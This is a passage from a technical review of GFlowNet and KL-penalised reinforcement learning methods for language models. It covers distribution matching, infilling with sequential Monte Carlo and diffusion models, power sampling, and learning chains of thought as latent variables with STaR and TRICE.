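The losses also closely resemble some used in reinforcement learning. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning adds a bonus for randomness to the expected reward. A KL penalty is the same bonus plus an extra reward of (1/β) log π_ref(h), so the two settings are interchangeable.

Nachum, Norouzi and colleagues (2017), in *Bridging the Gap Between Value and Policy Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied what the optimal policy looks like in this setting. Let V(s) be the highest total of reward and bonus obtainable from state s onwards. Ignoring discounting, the optimal policy satisfies the following equation for every stretch of actions from sᵢ to sⱼ:

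V(sᵢ) − V(sⱼ) = Σ [reward − (1/β) log π(action)]

Path consistency learning minimises the squared difference between the two sides of its consistency equation, using both fresh and replayed episodes. In text generation, where the reward comes only at the end, setting V = (1/β) log F turns this equation into the condition behind subtrajectory balance. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the two losses are equivalent for sequences, and that Guo and colleagues had already applied path consistency to text generation in 2021, in work on soft Q-learning. The ability to learn from old samples thus comes from this type of squared loss, which researchers used in reinforcement learning before GFlowNets existed.

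Bengio and colleagues showed in 2021 that maximum-entropy reinforcement learning solves the GFlowNet problem when each object can be built in only one order, as text is. *Generative Flow Networks as Entropy-Regularized RL* (Tiapkin, Naumov and colleagues, 2023) extended this to objects with several possible orders, such as molecules. It gives the policy a reward of log R at the end and the logarithm of the backward policy at each earlier step, and sets the weight of the entropy bonus to 1. With these settings, an existing reinforcement learning algorithm, Munchausen DQN, found more distinct high-scoring molecules than trajectory balance or subtrajectory balance did.

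Tiapkin and colleagues also found a flaw in the original molecule experiment, in which PPO's best molecules were more alike than the GFlowNet's. The PPO runs had an entropy weight below 1 and no intermediate rewards, so they converged to a different distribution from the GFlowNet's. For example, lowering the entropy weight from 1 to 0.5 squares the scores in the target if nothing else changes. A sharper target may explain part of PPO's lower variety.

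### The differences that remain

Many current recipes have no KL term. Dymetman cites two papers from 2025 that recommend dropping it as too conservative for long reasoning. Dropping the term is different from giving it a very small weight. As the weight approaches zero, the optimum approaches the reference model restricted to correct answers, which gives probabilities of 0.968 and 0.032 in the example. At exactly zero, every distribution over correct answers is optimal, as in the random-integer task, and the one the policy reaches depends on the path of training.

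That path favours the common method. Under gradient ascent on the example's three logits, with exact gradients and no sampling noise, each logit changes at a rate of π(h) · (r(h) − average reward), so the common method's logit at first rises 30 times as fast as the rare method's. By the time accuracy reaches 95%, the ratio of their probabilities has grown from 30 to about 190, and the rare method's probability has fallen from the reference model's 0.010 to 0.005. A KL penalty would eventually reverse this, but slowly, because the correction is also proportional to the rare method's probability.

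The temperature often differs too. In a Bayesian posterior, β is fixed at 1, whereas in reinforcement learning the penalty weight is a setting to tune. The same β can also have very different effects depending on the reference model's accuracy. Dymetman calculates that for the optimal policy to give 90% correct answers, β must be 4.4 if the reference model is right 10% of the time, but 2.2 if it is right half the time.

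If the penalty is measured against the latest version of the policy instead of a fixed model, β effectively grows during training. With β = 1, the target is π_ref(h) · exp(2 r(h)) in the second full round and π_ref(h) · exp(10 r(h)) in the tenth.

The penalty can also be computed in the other direction, as KL(π_ref ‖ π). GX-Chen and colleagues note that GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a variant of PPO that compares several answers to the same prompt, may in practice have estimated this version. It has a different optimum, in which the probability of a text is proportional to π_ref(h)/(Λ − r(h)), with Λ chosen so that the probabilities add up to one. At the same weight of 1/5, the probabilities in the example become 0.843 and 0.028 for the two correct methods and 0.129 for wrong answers. Wrong answers are more likely than under the first penalty, but the ratio between the correct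 methods is still 30 to 1.

Two training methods with the same optimum can still produce different policies. Li and Li (2026) tested this in *LAD* with a choice among 50 options whose target distribution had three peaks. They set GRPO's KL penalty so that its theoretical optimum matched that of their distribution-matching loss. After 4,000 steps, GRPO had concentrated on a single option, while their loss had recovered all three peaks. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter model to answer "1" or "2", with equal reward for both. Under ordinary KL-penalised training, all but one run settled on a single answer, usually "1", which the base model already preferred. The optimum preserves the base model's preference, so any run that settled on "2" must have ended far from that optimum.

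Researchers disagree about the main cause of such collapses. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) attributes them to the divergence, arguing that even FlowRL, a GFlowNet-based method for reasoning models, remains prone to collapse because it minimises KL(π ‖ p), which penalises a policy only lightly for missing part of the target. *The Choice of Divergence* (Li and colleagues, 2026) also treats the divergence as the neglected factor. GX-Chen and colleagues in effect argue that the shape of the target matters more, because a flexible enough model can reach the same target under either divergence.

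An experiment by Dymetman suggests when each side is right. The task is to write three symbols from an alphabet of three, and a sequence is correct if its first and last symbols match. The policy sees only the previous symbol, so it cannot represent the target. At β = 10 it put 97% of its probability on one of the nine correct sequences. At high β its total variation distance (on a scale from 0 to 1) from the reference model restricted to correct answers was about 0.67, although a policy of the same form could have reached about 0.37. The direction of the divergence matters here because the policy can only approximate the target. But when Dymetman used a model that could represent the target, gradient ascent from the reference model still collapsed at high β, so limited capacity does not fully explain the collapse.

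### Standard algorithms as distribution matching

In 2026 several papers extended this interpretation to algorithms without an explicit KL penalty. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) identifies a target and a divergence for each main stage of training. The last row adds the case derived above.

| Training method | Target p | Divergence |
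|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | text in the dataset | KL(p ‖ π) |
| Supervised fine-tuning | example answers | KL(p ‖ π) |
| Distillation on a teacher's answers | teacher model | KL(p ‖ π) |
| On-policy distillation | teacher model | KL(π ‖ p) |
| Reinforcement learning, reward 0 or 1 | the policy's own correct answers | KL(p ‖ π), to first order |
| MaxRL | the policy's own correct answers | KL(p ‖ π) |
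| Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty | π_ref · exp(β r)/Z | KL(π ‖ p) |

A short calculation gives the reinforcement learning rows. If the policy is correct with probability ρ, its distribution restricted to correct answers is π⁺(h) = π(h)/ρ, and KL(π⁺ ‖ π) = −log ρ. Minimising this divergence maximises log ρ, the objective of a recent variant called MaxRL, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning maximises ρ. The two gradients point in the same direction for any one prompt, and differ only in how much weight each prompt gets.

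In these two rows, the target moves with the policy. An ideal update multiplies the probability of every correct answer by the same factor, so it leaves π⁺ unchanged. But real updates use small batches. With 16 samples per batch, the rare method in the example is absent from 85% of batches at the start, and nothing restores the original ratio between correct answers if it drifts. *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about GRPO, which in its idealised model preserves these ratios on average but lets them drift under sampling noise. In the same model, STaR, which fine-tunes a model on its own successful reasoning, lets one correct answer crowd out the others. DPO, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, makes the probabilities of correct answers more equal.

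Huang and colleagues show that unbiased noise in the updates can by itself reduce the variety of a policy's answers. Suppose a policy chooses between two answers with probability 0.5 each, and a noisy update moves the first answer's probability to 0.4 or 0.6 with equal chance. The average probability is still 0.5, but the entropy falls from 0.693 to 0.673 in both cases. Their theorem covers a model trained repeatedly on its own samples, under a concavity condition on the entropy. Entropy also fell in their experiments, including one that gave every sample a reward of −1, which might be expected to spread the probabilities out.

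Huang and colleagues penalise only changes in the proportions among correct answers. In the example, moving from the reference model to 0.968, 0.032 and 0 incurs a penalty of 1.17 under an ordinary KL penalty of weight 1 and zero under theirs. Like the ordinary penalty, theirs keeps the common method 30 times as likely as the rare one. When they trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with GRPO, the new penalty at weight 1 preserved the distribution over correct answers about as well as an ordinary penalty at weight 0.3, with consistently higher accuracy.

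## Can a trained sampler fill in missing text, and when is it better than searching each time?

For infilling, the target is the posterior over the missing middle text described earlier, with R(h) = π_ref(h, y | x). In 2023, Hu and colleagues trained one sampler for this target and another to find likely next sentences. Both experiments used GPT-2-family models, which are tiny by current standards, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

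### Writing the fourth sentence of a story

ROCStories is a collection of five-sentence stories about everyday life. The model is given the first three sentences and the last, and has to write the fourth, which often contains the turning point. Hu and colleagues put the beginning and the ending into the policy's prompt so that one network could handle every story. They trained it on 900 stories and tested it on 100 others. One baseline prompted the model for the missing sentence, and the other used supervised fine-tuning on the original fourth sentences of the same 900 stories.

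| Method | BERTScore | BLEU-4 | GPT-4 rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.081 | 1.3 | 2.4 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.094 | 1.6 | 2.7 |
| GFlowNet fine-tuning | 0.184 | 2.1 | 3.4 |
| Original sentences | – | – | 4.3 |

BERTScore measures how close the generated sentence is in meaning to the original, and BLEU-4 measures how many short word sequences the two share. GPT-4 rated the completed story's coherence from 1 to 5.

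The method used more story data than the figure of 900 suggests. None of the pretrained models that Hu and colleagues tried gave high probabilities to plausible stories, so they first fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on the entire ROCStories training set for 20 epochs. This model supplied the scores and was the starting point for the policy. *Amortizing intractable inference in diffusion models for vision, language, and control* (Venkatraman, Jain and colleagues, 2024) later tested the same three methods with a starting model that had not been trained on the stories, although a story-tuned model still did the scoring. BERTScore was 0.102 for the GFlowNet, 0.013 for supervised fine-tuning and 0.005 for prompting. The ranking was unchanged, but the GFlowNet's score was little more than half its earlier value. Nine hundred stories were therefore enough to turn a good model of stories into an infiller,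 but this doesn't show that the task can be learned from 900 stories alone.

Part of the GFlowNet's lead in the GPT-4 ratings may come from learning where to stop. Most of the baseline outputs that Hu and colleagues print break off partway through a second sentence, while most of the GFlowNet's are single finished sentences. Cutting the baselines' outputs at the first full stop would have made the comparison fairer. The grading instructions are also a problem, because the fourth sentence of their sample story deserving the lowest rating is a garbled output from the supervised model for one of the test stories.

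Neither kind of measure tests whether the samples follow the posterior. BERTScore and BLEU-4 compare each sample with the one sentence a person wrote, so a different middle that works equally well can score poorly. The samples vary in quality. In one test story, Ken's beer bottle bursts in the freezer, and he ends up drinking a warm beer instead. The trained sampler's middles include "He tried to clean up the freezer", which fits, and "He decided to stop drinking beer", which contradicts the ending. The target was also slightly sharper than the true posterior by the end of training, because Hu and colleagues raised the joint probability to the power 1/0.85, or about 1.18.

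### Searching through partial texts

Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) can approximate the same posterior without training a policy. It extends a population of partial texts one token at a time, weights each text by how well it matches the target so far, and from time to time replaces low-weight texts with copies of high-weight ones. *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs* (Lew, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2023) introduces a software library for this. The user writes a short program that combines calls to a language model with conditions on the text, and SMC approximates the posterior that the program defines.

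This works best when you can tell from a partial text whether it will meet the conditions. A ban on certain words is easy to enforce after every token, but with a fixed ending, it is hard to tell whether a middle will fit until it is complete. By then, every middle in the population may lead somewhere else. The ideal weight for a partial middle would include π_ref(y | x, h₁ … hᵢ), but computing this requires the same enormous sum that makes it hard to build h token by token.

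Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, train a network to estimate this sum and call the estimate a twist function. Multiplying the reference model's next-token probabilities by the twist and renormalising approximates the correct next-token distribution, so the twist can guide generation directly as well as weight the population. The flow F in subtrajectory balance is the probability of the partial text under π_ref multiplied by the ideal twist. Learning a guide for a search and learning a policy are therefore two ways of estimating the same thing. The search has the advantage that its weights correct for a poor guide, so with a large enough population the samples still follow the target.

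Zhao and colleagues tested the guides on rare stories that a classifier rates as more than 99% likely to be toxic. Plain sampling from the reference model can need hundreds of thousands of attempts to find one. SMC with learned twists eventually approximated the target closely, even when the reference model proposed the tokens. When the twists also proposed the tokens, the method needed a population orders of magnitude smaller, and the copying step no longer made a difference.

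The same paper describes a way around the lack of posterior samples. A model writes a whole story from start to finish, and the story is then cut into a beginning, middle and ending. Because the three parts come from the model's joint distribution, the middle is an exact posterior sample given that beginning and ending. One middle for each ending is enough for training, since the network learns from many endings at once.

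Zhao and colleagues used this trick on a 33-million-parameter model of children's stories, with a fixed opening, 15-token middles and 10-token endings. Averaged over 2,000 endings, a policy trained by maximum likelihood on the exact samples came closest to the posterior, with a KL(π ‖ p) of 13.3 and a KL(p ‖ π) of 4.9. The figures were 19.4 and 14.1 for PPO, and 20.3 and 7.4 for sampling with the best of the learned twists. The maximum-likelihood policy was still far from exact, since a KL(p ‖ π) of 4.9 means that it gave a typical middle from the posterior about 1/134 of the correct probability. On two tasks with one fixed target each, the best methods had divergences of about 1 or less, so it seems much harder for one network to handle thousands of different endings.

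The comparison did not include a GFlowNet, but it weakens the case for using one in plain infilling, where the model's own text provides unlimited correct examples for ordinary supervised training. These examples contain only endings that the model tends to write, which may be quite different from a person's. Deleting sentences from human-written text also gives training data, though not posterior samples. According to *Diffusion LMs Can Approximate Optimal Infilling Lengths Implicitly* (2026), early infilling models such as BART and T5 learned by restoring deleted spans in this way. GFlowNet losses are more useful when the model can't supply correct examples directly, for example when the target is a sharpened distribution.

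An exact sample can also provide some of the diagnostics that amortised samplers otherwise lack. On average, SMC gives a lower bound on log Z. Zhao and colleagues obtain an upper bound by running SMC again with one exact sample in the population and always keeping that sample. If the two bounds are close, they determine log Z accurately enough to estimate how far any trained policy is from its target in both directions.

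### Infilling with diffusion models

Masked diffusion language models, a common type, start with blanks and fill them in over several steps, in no fixed order. They can use the text on both sides of a gap, so they are a natural choice for infilling. In *Diffusion-LM Improves Controllable Text Generation* (2022), an early text diffusion model matched a model fine-tuned specifically for infilling, and human raters found no significant difference between the two.

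Venkatraman and colleagues trained such a model to sample from a posterior. Ordinary trajectory balance needs log π(h), but a diffusion model can reach the same text by many paths, and adding up their probabilities is infeasible. Their loss, relative trajectory balance, compares the trained model with the reference model on one complete path τ at a time:

L(τ) = (log Z_θ + log π(τ) − log π_ref(τ) − log r(h))²

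Here h is the text at the end of the path and r(h) is a positive score. If the loss is zero on every path, then π(τ) = π_ref(τ) · r(h)/Z. Adding up all paths that end in h gives π(h) = π_ref(h) · r(h)/Z, which is the posterior when r(h) is the probability of the ending. When each text has only one path, as in left-to-right generation, the loss is ordinary trajectory balance. According to the title of a later paper, *Relative Trajectory Balance is equivalent to Trust-PCL* (2025), the loss also has a counterpart in reinforcement learning, Trust-PCL, which is a version of path consistency learning with a KL penalty.

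For the ROCStories task, π_ref was a small diffusion model and r(h) came from the story-tuned GPT-2 Large. Training on 1,000 stories raised BERTScore to 0.156, compared with 0.102 for the left-to-right GFlowNet. The diffusion model already scored 0.092 without training when it saw both the beginning and the ending, so much of the trained model's lead over the GFlowNet may come from the type of model. Supervised training on 50,000 stories reached 0.182. Venkatraman and colleagues treat this as an upper bound, although their appendix reports that fine-tuning the diffusion model on the stories caused instabilities they could not fix.

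They call the quality of the text poor and attribute this to the weak reference model. In one sample, a character is told to "try to cut down on the amount amount". Some outputs are repetitive because the scoring model gives high probabilities to repetition. They also had a language model rate the stories for coherence, but found no statistically significant difference.

Later work on diffusion infilling has paid much attention to length. A masked diffusion model fills a set number of blanks, so someone has to choose the length of the missing text in advance. A left-to-right sampler determines the length as it writes, by choosing when to stop. In open-ended tasks, diffusion models usually start with too many blanks and fill the unused ones with padding, but in infilling the text after the gap is already in place. *Diffusion LMs Can Approximate Optimal Infilling Lengths Implicitly* argues,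 as its title indicates, that the models already contain information about the right length. *Birth, Death and Diff* (2026) instead presents a method that inserts tokens and corrects earlier ones, and cites several other recent methods for gaps of flexible length.

### Sharpening a whole sentence

Hu and colleagues' other task was to continue a text with a likely sentence. The target is π_ref(h | x)^β with β above 1, where h ends at the first full stop. Ordinary sampling rarely produces the most likely sentences, because much of the total probability is spread over a vast number of individually improbable ones.

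As shown earlier, lowering the temperature token by token gives a different distribution. Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Power Sampling*, derived the exact relation between the two. Split the probability of a sentence into three factors: one for the tokens so far, one for the next token hᵢ, and one for the rest of the sentence. Raise all three to the power β and add up the results over every possible rest. The first factor is the same for every candidate token, so it cancels when the probabilities are normalised. This leaves

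p(hᵢ | x, h₁ … hᵢ₋₁) ∝ π_ref(hᵢ | x, h₁ … hᵢ₋₁)^β · ζ(hᵢ)

where ζ(hᵢ) is the sum of π_ref(rest | x, h₁ … hᵢ)^β over every possible rest. Low-temperature sampling leaves out ζ. At β = 2, ζ is the chance that two independent continuations come out identical, so it is large when the model is nearly certain how the sentence will go on.

This explains the earlier example, in which A (probability 0.6) has ten equally likely endings and B (probability 0.4) has one. At β = 2, ζ is 10 × 0.1² = 0.1 for A and 1 for B. Multiplying by ζ changes the low-temperature weights from 0.36 and 0.16 to 0.036 and 0.16, so B becomes the more likely start. The difference between the two methods grows as β rises. The sharpened distribution concentrates on the most likely sentence, which starts with B and has probability 0.4. Low-temperature sampling approaches always picking the most likely next token, so it starts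 with A and produces a sentence with probability 0.06.

Hu and colleagues trained GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion parameters, to sample from the sharpened distribution. They used 1,000 prompts of one to three sentences from web pages and kept 50 for validation. For each prompt, they drew eight sentences, recorded the log-probability of the most likely one, and measured how much the eight differed in meaning. The strongest baseline was diverse beam search, which extends several likely partial sentences in parallel and penalises overlap between them.

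At the lower temperatures, the trained sampler produced more likely sentences than diverse beam search did. With five times as many beams, and about five times the compute, diverse beam search matched the sampler on likelihood, but its sentences were much more alike than the sampler's. For example, after "I want hockey to become a huge thing in Houston", diverse beam search produced "That's why I'm here" and "That's why I'm doing this", while the trained sampler produced "This is something I've always wanted" and a longer sentence about visiting an ice rink as a teenager. The factor of five includes only the compute used at generation time, and no people judged the sentences.

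A weakness of this target is that it favours short sentences. One of the trained sampler's printed continuations is just "Please share." If every token has a probability of 0.3, a given five-token sentence is 7 × 10⁷ times as likely as a given twenty-token sentence before any sharpening. Setting β to 1/0.875, as Hu and colleagues did for the samples they print, multiplies this advantage by a further 13, and setting β to 4 multiplies it by about 10²³ instead.

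### Power sampling

Interest in the sharpened target, which Karan and Du call the power distribution, returned in 2025 when their paper *Reasoning with Sampling* applied it to whole solutions to mathematics problems. They hoped to get the benefits of reinforcement learning from a base model without any training. Their theory was that reinforcement learning mostly raises the probability of solutions that were already likely under the base model.

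Power sampling is a form of MCMC. It writes the solution in blocks of 192 tokens and makes ten attempts at revision after each block. Each attempt picks a random position in the text so far, rewrites everything after it, and accepts or rejects the new version with the usual MCMC rule. At β = 4, Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 74.8% of the 500 competition problems in MATH500, compared with 49.6% with ordinary sampling and 78.5% after training with GRPO. Low-temperature sampling reached 69.0% with no extra computation, so it achieved about three quarters of power sampling's improvement over ordinary sampling. On programming problems, power sampling beat the GRPO model by 57.3% to 53.7%, although the GRPO model had been trained only on mathematics.

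Several papers in 2026 tried to reduce the computation this takes. Ji and colleagues estimate ζ for the most promising next tokens by generating a few continuations of each and averaging π_ref(rest)^(β−1). They correct for the bias from dividing one noisy estimate by another, and report responses more than ten times faster than with MCMC. *Power-SMC* uses SMC and raises β gradually, so that copies of a few partial solutions do not immediately replace the rest. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Where You Struggle*, point out that the sharpened distribution differs from the original mainly at a few places where the next token is uncertain. Choosing revision points uniformly therefore wastes most of the computation, so their method revises mostly at those places.

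Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, conclude that none of these methods really samples from the sharpened distribution at realistic compute budgets. The log-probabilities of long continuations vary by tens or hundreds, and raising the probabilities to a power magnifies the differences. If two continuations have log-probabilities of −100 and −110, the first has 10¹³ times the weight of the second in the estimate of ζ at β = 4, so a single continuation determines the estimate. MCMC behaves almost like hill climbing, accepting only likelier texts. In a run of Power-SMC with 64 partial solutions, the weights became so uneven within 64 tokens that the partial solutions were worth only about eight equally weighted samples, and the final texts came from only six openings.

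Talwar and colleagues then trained a sampler for the same target. The previous section's result on KL penalties implies that the power distribution is the optimum of KL-penalised reinforcement learning when the reward is proportional to log π_ref(h | x). Their method, Power-RLOO, optimises this objective with on-policy policy gradients. On fresh samples, its average gradient is the same as that of trajectory balance, up to scale, so the experiment is close to a modern repeat of the sentence-continuation test with much longer texts. The trained model always samples at temperature 1/β, so before training it already matches low-temperature sampling and only has to learn the correction for ζ.

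The table gives the percentage of MATH500 problems solved at β = 4. Best-of-16 generates 16 low-temperature solutions and keeps the one with the highest average log-probability per token. The version with selection also copies the four most likely partial solutions every 64 tokens and drops the rest.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B base | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Phi-3.5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 39.0 | 73.1 | 38.9 |
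| Low temperature | 63.1 | 75.4 | 41.7 |
| Power-SMC | 70.6 | 76.9 | 46.6 |
| Best-of-16 | 67.2 | 77.0 | 43.8 |
| Best-of-16 with selection | 70.0 | 76.9 | 45.6 |
| Trained sampler | collapsed | 78.4 | 43.6 |

Picking likely solutions without trying to match a distribution did about as well as Power-SMC. The trained sampler was best on one model, worse than search on another, and useless on the third, where it produced extremely short answers. With 500 problems, differences of one or two points could be chance. The trained sampler's largest lead was on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, where Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 41.0% after training and 35.1% with low-temperature sampling. GPQA has only 198 questions, so each score has a standard error of about 3.5 points.

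Talwar and colleagues attribute the collapse to the target distribution, which favours short texts, as the calculation above illustrates. Search methods avoid the collapse because they never get close to that distribution. The original power-sampling results support this explanation. Solutions from the MCMC sampler averaged 679 tokens, compared with 600 from ordinary sampling, which would be surprising if the sampler had reached a distribution that strongly favours short texts. The collapse did not occur in the instruction-tuned Qwen model, where training had already established a sensible length.

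It is uncertain how close the trained sampler came to its target. The training loss equals KL(π ‖ p) minus log Z, so a falling loss shows that the sampler is getting closer, but the remaining distance can't be calculated without Z. As evidence that the trained sampler matches the target better than Power-SMC does, Talwar and colleagues report that its texts became likelier as β rose, as they should, while the likelihood of Power-SMC's texts stayed in the same narrow range.

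### When training pays for itself

If each search takes as much compute as K ordinary generations and training takes as much as C generations, training a sampler and using it takes less total compute than searching each time after C/(K − 1) requests.

In the story experiment, training processed about a million middles if each of its 1,000 updates used 16 batches of 64 texts, as the published settings suggest. The trained sampler would start to save compute over searching after roughly 10,000 stories if the search generates 100 middles per story, and after more than 110,000 if it generates ten. These estimates favour training because they leave out the compute needed for gradients. For a few hundred stories, searching takes less compute.

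Longer texts favour training over power sampling with MCMC, which generates about NT/(4B) times as many tokens as ordinary sampling, where N is the number of revision attempts per block, T the length of the text and B the block size. With N = 10, T = 679 and B = 192, this gives the factor of 8.84 reported earlier. If training took as much compute as 100,000 generations, it would use less compute overall after about 12,800 answers. For texts ten times as long, the factor would be 88 and training would use less compute after about 1,100 answers of that length, if it still took the compute of 100,000 generations and the same settings still worked. Best-of-16 takes 16 generations however long the text is, and can run them all at once, so the user waits little longer than for one.

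These sums hold only if the task stays the same and the trained sampler is as good as the search it replaces, and the results for Phi-3.5-mini and the base Qwen model show that it may not be. A new reference model, or a new value of β for a sampler trained at only one, requires further training, whereas a search needs only a change of settings. The two approaches can also be combined by drawing several texts from an imperfect trained sampler and choosing one with probability proportional to R(h)/π(h), which brings the result closer to the target. This takes fewer draws when the sampler is better.

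## Can chains of thought be learned as hidden causes of an answer?

A chain of thought is the text that a language model writes on the way to an answer. It can take the place of the missing middle of a story, with a question x before it and an answer y after it. The probability that the model answers y is then a sum over every chain of thought h that it might write first:

P(y | x) = Σ_h π_ref(h | x) · π_ref(y | x, h)

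Statisticians call this a latent-variable model, because h is latent, or hidden. Many training sets contain questions and answers but not the reasoning in between. The posterior over that reasoning is

π_ref(h | x, y) = π_ref(h | x) · π_ref(y | x, h) / P(y | x)

A chain has a high posterior probability if the model is likely to generate it from the question alone and the chain then makes the answer y likely. As in infilling, the posterior's numerator is the score R(h) and its denominator is Z.

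Suppose there are only three chains for some question, and y is the correct answer.

| Chain of thought | π_ref(h given x) | Chance that it leads to y | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess from the wording | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| Work through the steps | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.56 |
| Misread the question | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.13 |

The products add up to 0.16, so the model answers correctly 16% of the time. A sampler that matched the posterior would work through the steps 56% of the time instead of 10%, and would raise accuracy on this question to 54%.

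### Samplers with and without the answer

A sampler π(h | x, y) that takes both the question x and the answer y can suggest how someone might reach that answer, but it can't be used on a new question, whose answer is unknown. A sampler π(h | x) takes only the question, and y affects it only through the score during training. After training, the sampler generates a chain h for a new question, and the reference model produces an answer from the question and the chain. Hu and colleagues used this second design for reasoning, but gave the sampler both x and y for infilling.

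The second design works best when each question has one correct answer. If a question has several, the target posterior changes with the answer y while the sampler's input stays the same. If the training answers came from the reference model, the average of the posteriors over those answers would be π_ref(h | x), so the answers would carry no information about how to reason better.

Because the sampler produces varied chains, a user can draw several, get an answer from each, and take the most common answer. This approximates the sum over h and is known as Bayesian model averaging. The same vote over ordinary samples is called self-consistency. *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference* (Phan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2023) interprets it as an estimate of the most likely answer under P(y | x). On a yes-or-no question where each chain is right 60% of the time, ten independent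 votes are right 73% of the time. Voting lowers accuracy on questions where most chains lead to the same wrong answer.

### The expectation-maximisation loop

So far the reference model has stayed frozen. Training can also change the model itself to raise P(y | x) on known question-answer pairs. Now let P stand for the probabilities of the model in training. The sum over h is too large to compute, but its gradient has a convenient form:

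∇ log P(y | x) = Σ_h P(h | x, y) ∇ log P(h, y | x)

This is the gradient of ordinary supervised training on a chain and its answer, averaged over the posterior. Anyone who can draw chains from the posterior can therefore train the model on them as if a person had written them. The expectation-maximisation (EM) loop alternates between two steps:

1. In the expectation step, draw chains from the posterior of the current model, or from a sampler trained to approximate it.
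2. In the maximisation step, fine-tune the model on those chains and their answers.

The loop then repeats with the updated model, which has a new posterior. If the maximisation step in the example changes only how often the model writes each chain, the posterior column becomes the new first column, and accuracy rises from 16% to 54%. A second round raises it to 84%, and further rounds bring it closer to 90%, the accuracy of a model that always works through the steps. Repeating the loop therefore removes variety among chains that differ in reliability, even though each expectation step samples from a varied posterior. Equally reliable chains keep their relative probabilities.

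### The experiments of 2023

Hu and colleagues tested the approach on two reasoning tasks with the instruction-tuned GPT-J, a weak model by current standards. In the first task, the model classified sentences about films as objective or subjective. The hidden text was a reason of at most five tokens, which filled the gap in "This review is …, so it is subjective." At test time, the sampler generated ten reasons for each sentence, and the majority answer was used. The supervised baseline learned to predict the label directly. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

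| Method | 10 labels | 20 labels | 50 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled examples in the prompt | 61.3 | 61.8 | 65.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 64.3 | 69.1 | 89.7 |
| GFlowNet fine-tuning | 71.4 | 81.1 | 87.7 |
| GFlowNet, then supervised fine-tuning | 75.2 | 78.7 | 89.9 |

The last row shows one round of the EM loop, with the GFlowNet as the expectation step. This round helped with 10 and 50 labels and hurt with 20. The GFlowNet led supervised fine-tuning by 12 points with 20 labels, but the lead disappeared with 50.

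Even the early lead depended on starting training with possible reasons that Hu and colleagues had prompted the model to give and put in the replay buffer. Without these, accuracy with 10, 20 and 50 labels was 64.7%, 68.7% and 77.0%, which is no better than supervised fine-tuning at 10 or 20 labels and much worse at 50. Removing voting as well had a smaller effect, lowering accuracy by a further one to three points.

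The second task was adding and subtracting small integers. Whenever the model wrote an equals sign, a calculator evaluated the last two terms before it. The model had to break up a sum such as 9 + 4 − 8 into "9 + 4 = 13, 13 − 8 = 5". Training used 1,000 questions with answers, plus 50 worked solutions that went into the replay buffer at the start. The training questions combined three or four numbers, and the test also included sums of five. The table again shows the percentage of correct answers.

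| Method | 3 numbers | 4 numbers | 5 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 worked solutions in the prompt | 35.5 | 21.0 | 10.5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions | 72.1 | 19.6 | 12.8 |
| PPO | 30.6 | 13.7 | 5.6 |
| GFlowNet with 50 worked solutions | 95.2 | 75.4 | 40.7 |
| GFlowNet with no worked solutions | 22.6 | 5.8 | 3.4 |

Hu and colleagues blame PPO's result partly on the score. GPT-J gives high probabilities to some useless chains, and PPO learned to produce them. For 8 + 7 + 2 + 7, the PPO model repeated the sum without calling the calculator, and this text has about 11,000 times the score of the correct solution. In their view, the GFlowNet avoided the problem because it matched the whole distribution instead of settling on one high-scoring text. However, a sampler that matched these scores exactly would repeat the sum about 11,000 times as often as it gave the correct solution,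 which weakens any claim that the method resists flawed rewards. The worked solutions are a better explanation of the gap, because without them the GFlowNet did worse than PPO on sums of every length. Adding ten of them raised its accuracy on the three lengths to 58.6%, 52.3% and 20.2%.

### STaR and TRICE

Two other methods learn from question-answer pairs without a GFlowNet. *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which also uses GPT-J, trains the model in a loop. Given a few worked examples, the model writes one chain and an answer for every training question. *STaR* keeps the chains that end in the correct answer, fine-tunes the original model on them, and uses the fine-tuned model to write the next round of chains.

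If the chains are ordinary random samples and each one either leads to y or does not, keeping only the successful ones samples exactly from the posterior. STaR instead picks the most likely token at each step, so it gets at most one chain per question, and a question that the model never solves contributes nothing. Zelikman and colleagues therefore added a step called rationalisation, in which the model sees the correct answer to each failed question as a hint and writes a chain that leads to it. The training example omits the hint, as if the model had found the answer without it.

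On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, STaR reached 68.8% without rationalisation and 72.5% with it. GPT-J fine-tuned to answer directly reached 60.0%, and GPT-3, which is about thirty times larger, reached 73.0%. On the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, direct answering reached 5.8%, STaR without rationalisation 10.1%, and STaR with it 10.7%. Rationalisation helped little on GSM8K because its hints added usable chains for only 0.5% of the training questions.

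Phan and colleagues replaced the filter with MCMC in a method called TRICE. For each question, it stores one chain h in memory and draws a new chain h′ from the current model, which sees only the question. The usual MCMC rule accepts h′ with probability

min(1, P(y | x, h′) / P(y | x, h))

In their set-up the answer is the last line of the chain, so both probabilities are 0 or 1. Once the memory holds a correct chain, the rule accepts every new correct chain and rejects every wrong one. A question that the model solves 1% of the time gets a new correct chain about once in a hundred attempts, but the stored one contributes to every update in the meantime. Hard questions therefore stay in training, though the model learns from chains that an earlier version of it wrote. A refinement also uses wrong chains, subtracting a multiple of their gradient, which reduces noise and makes those chains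 less likely.

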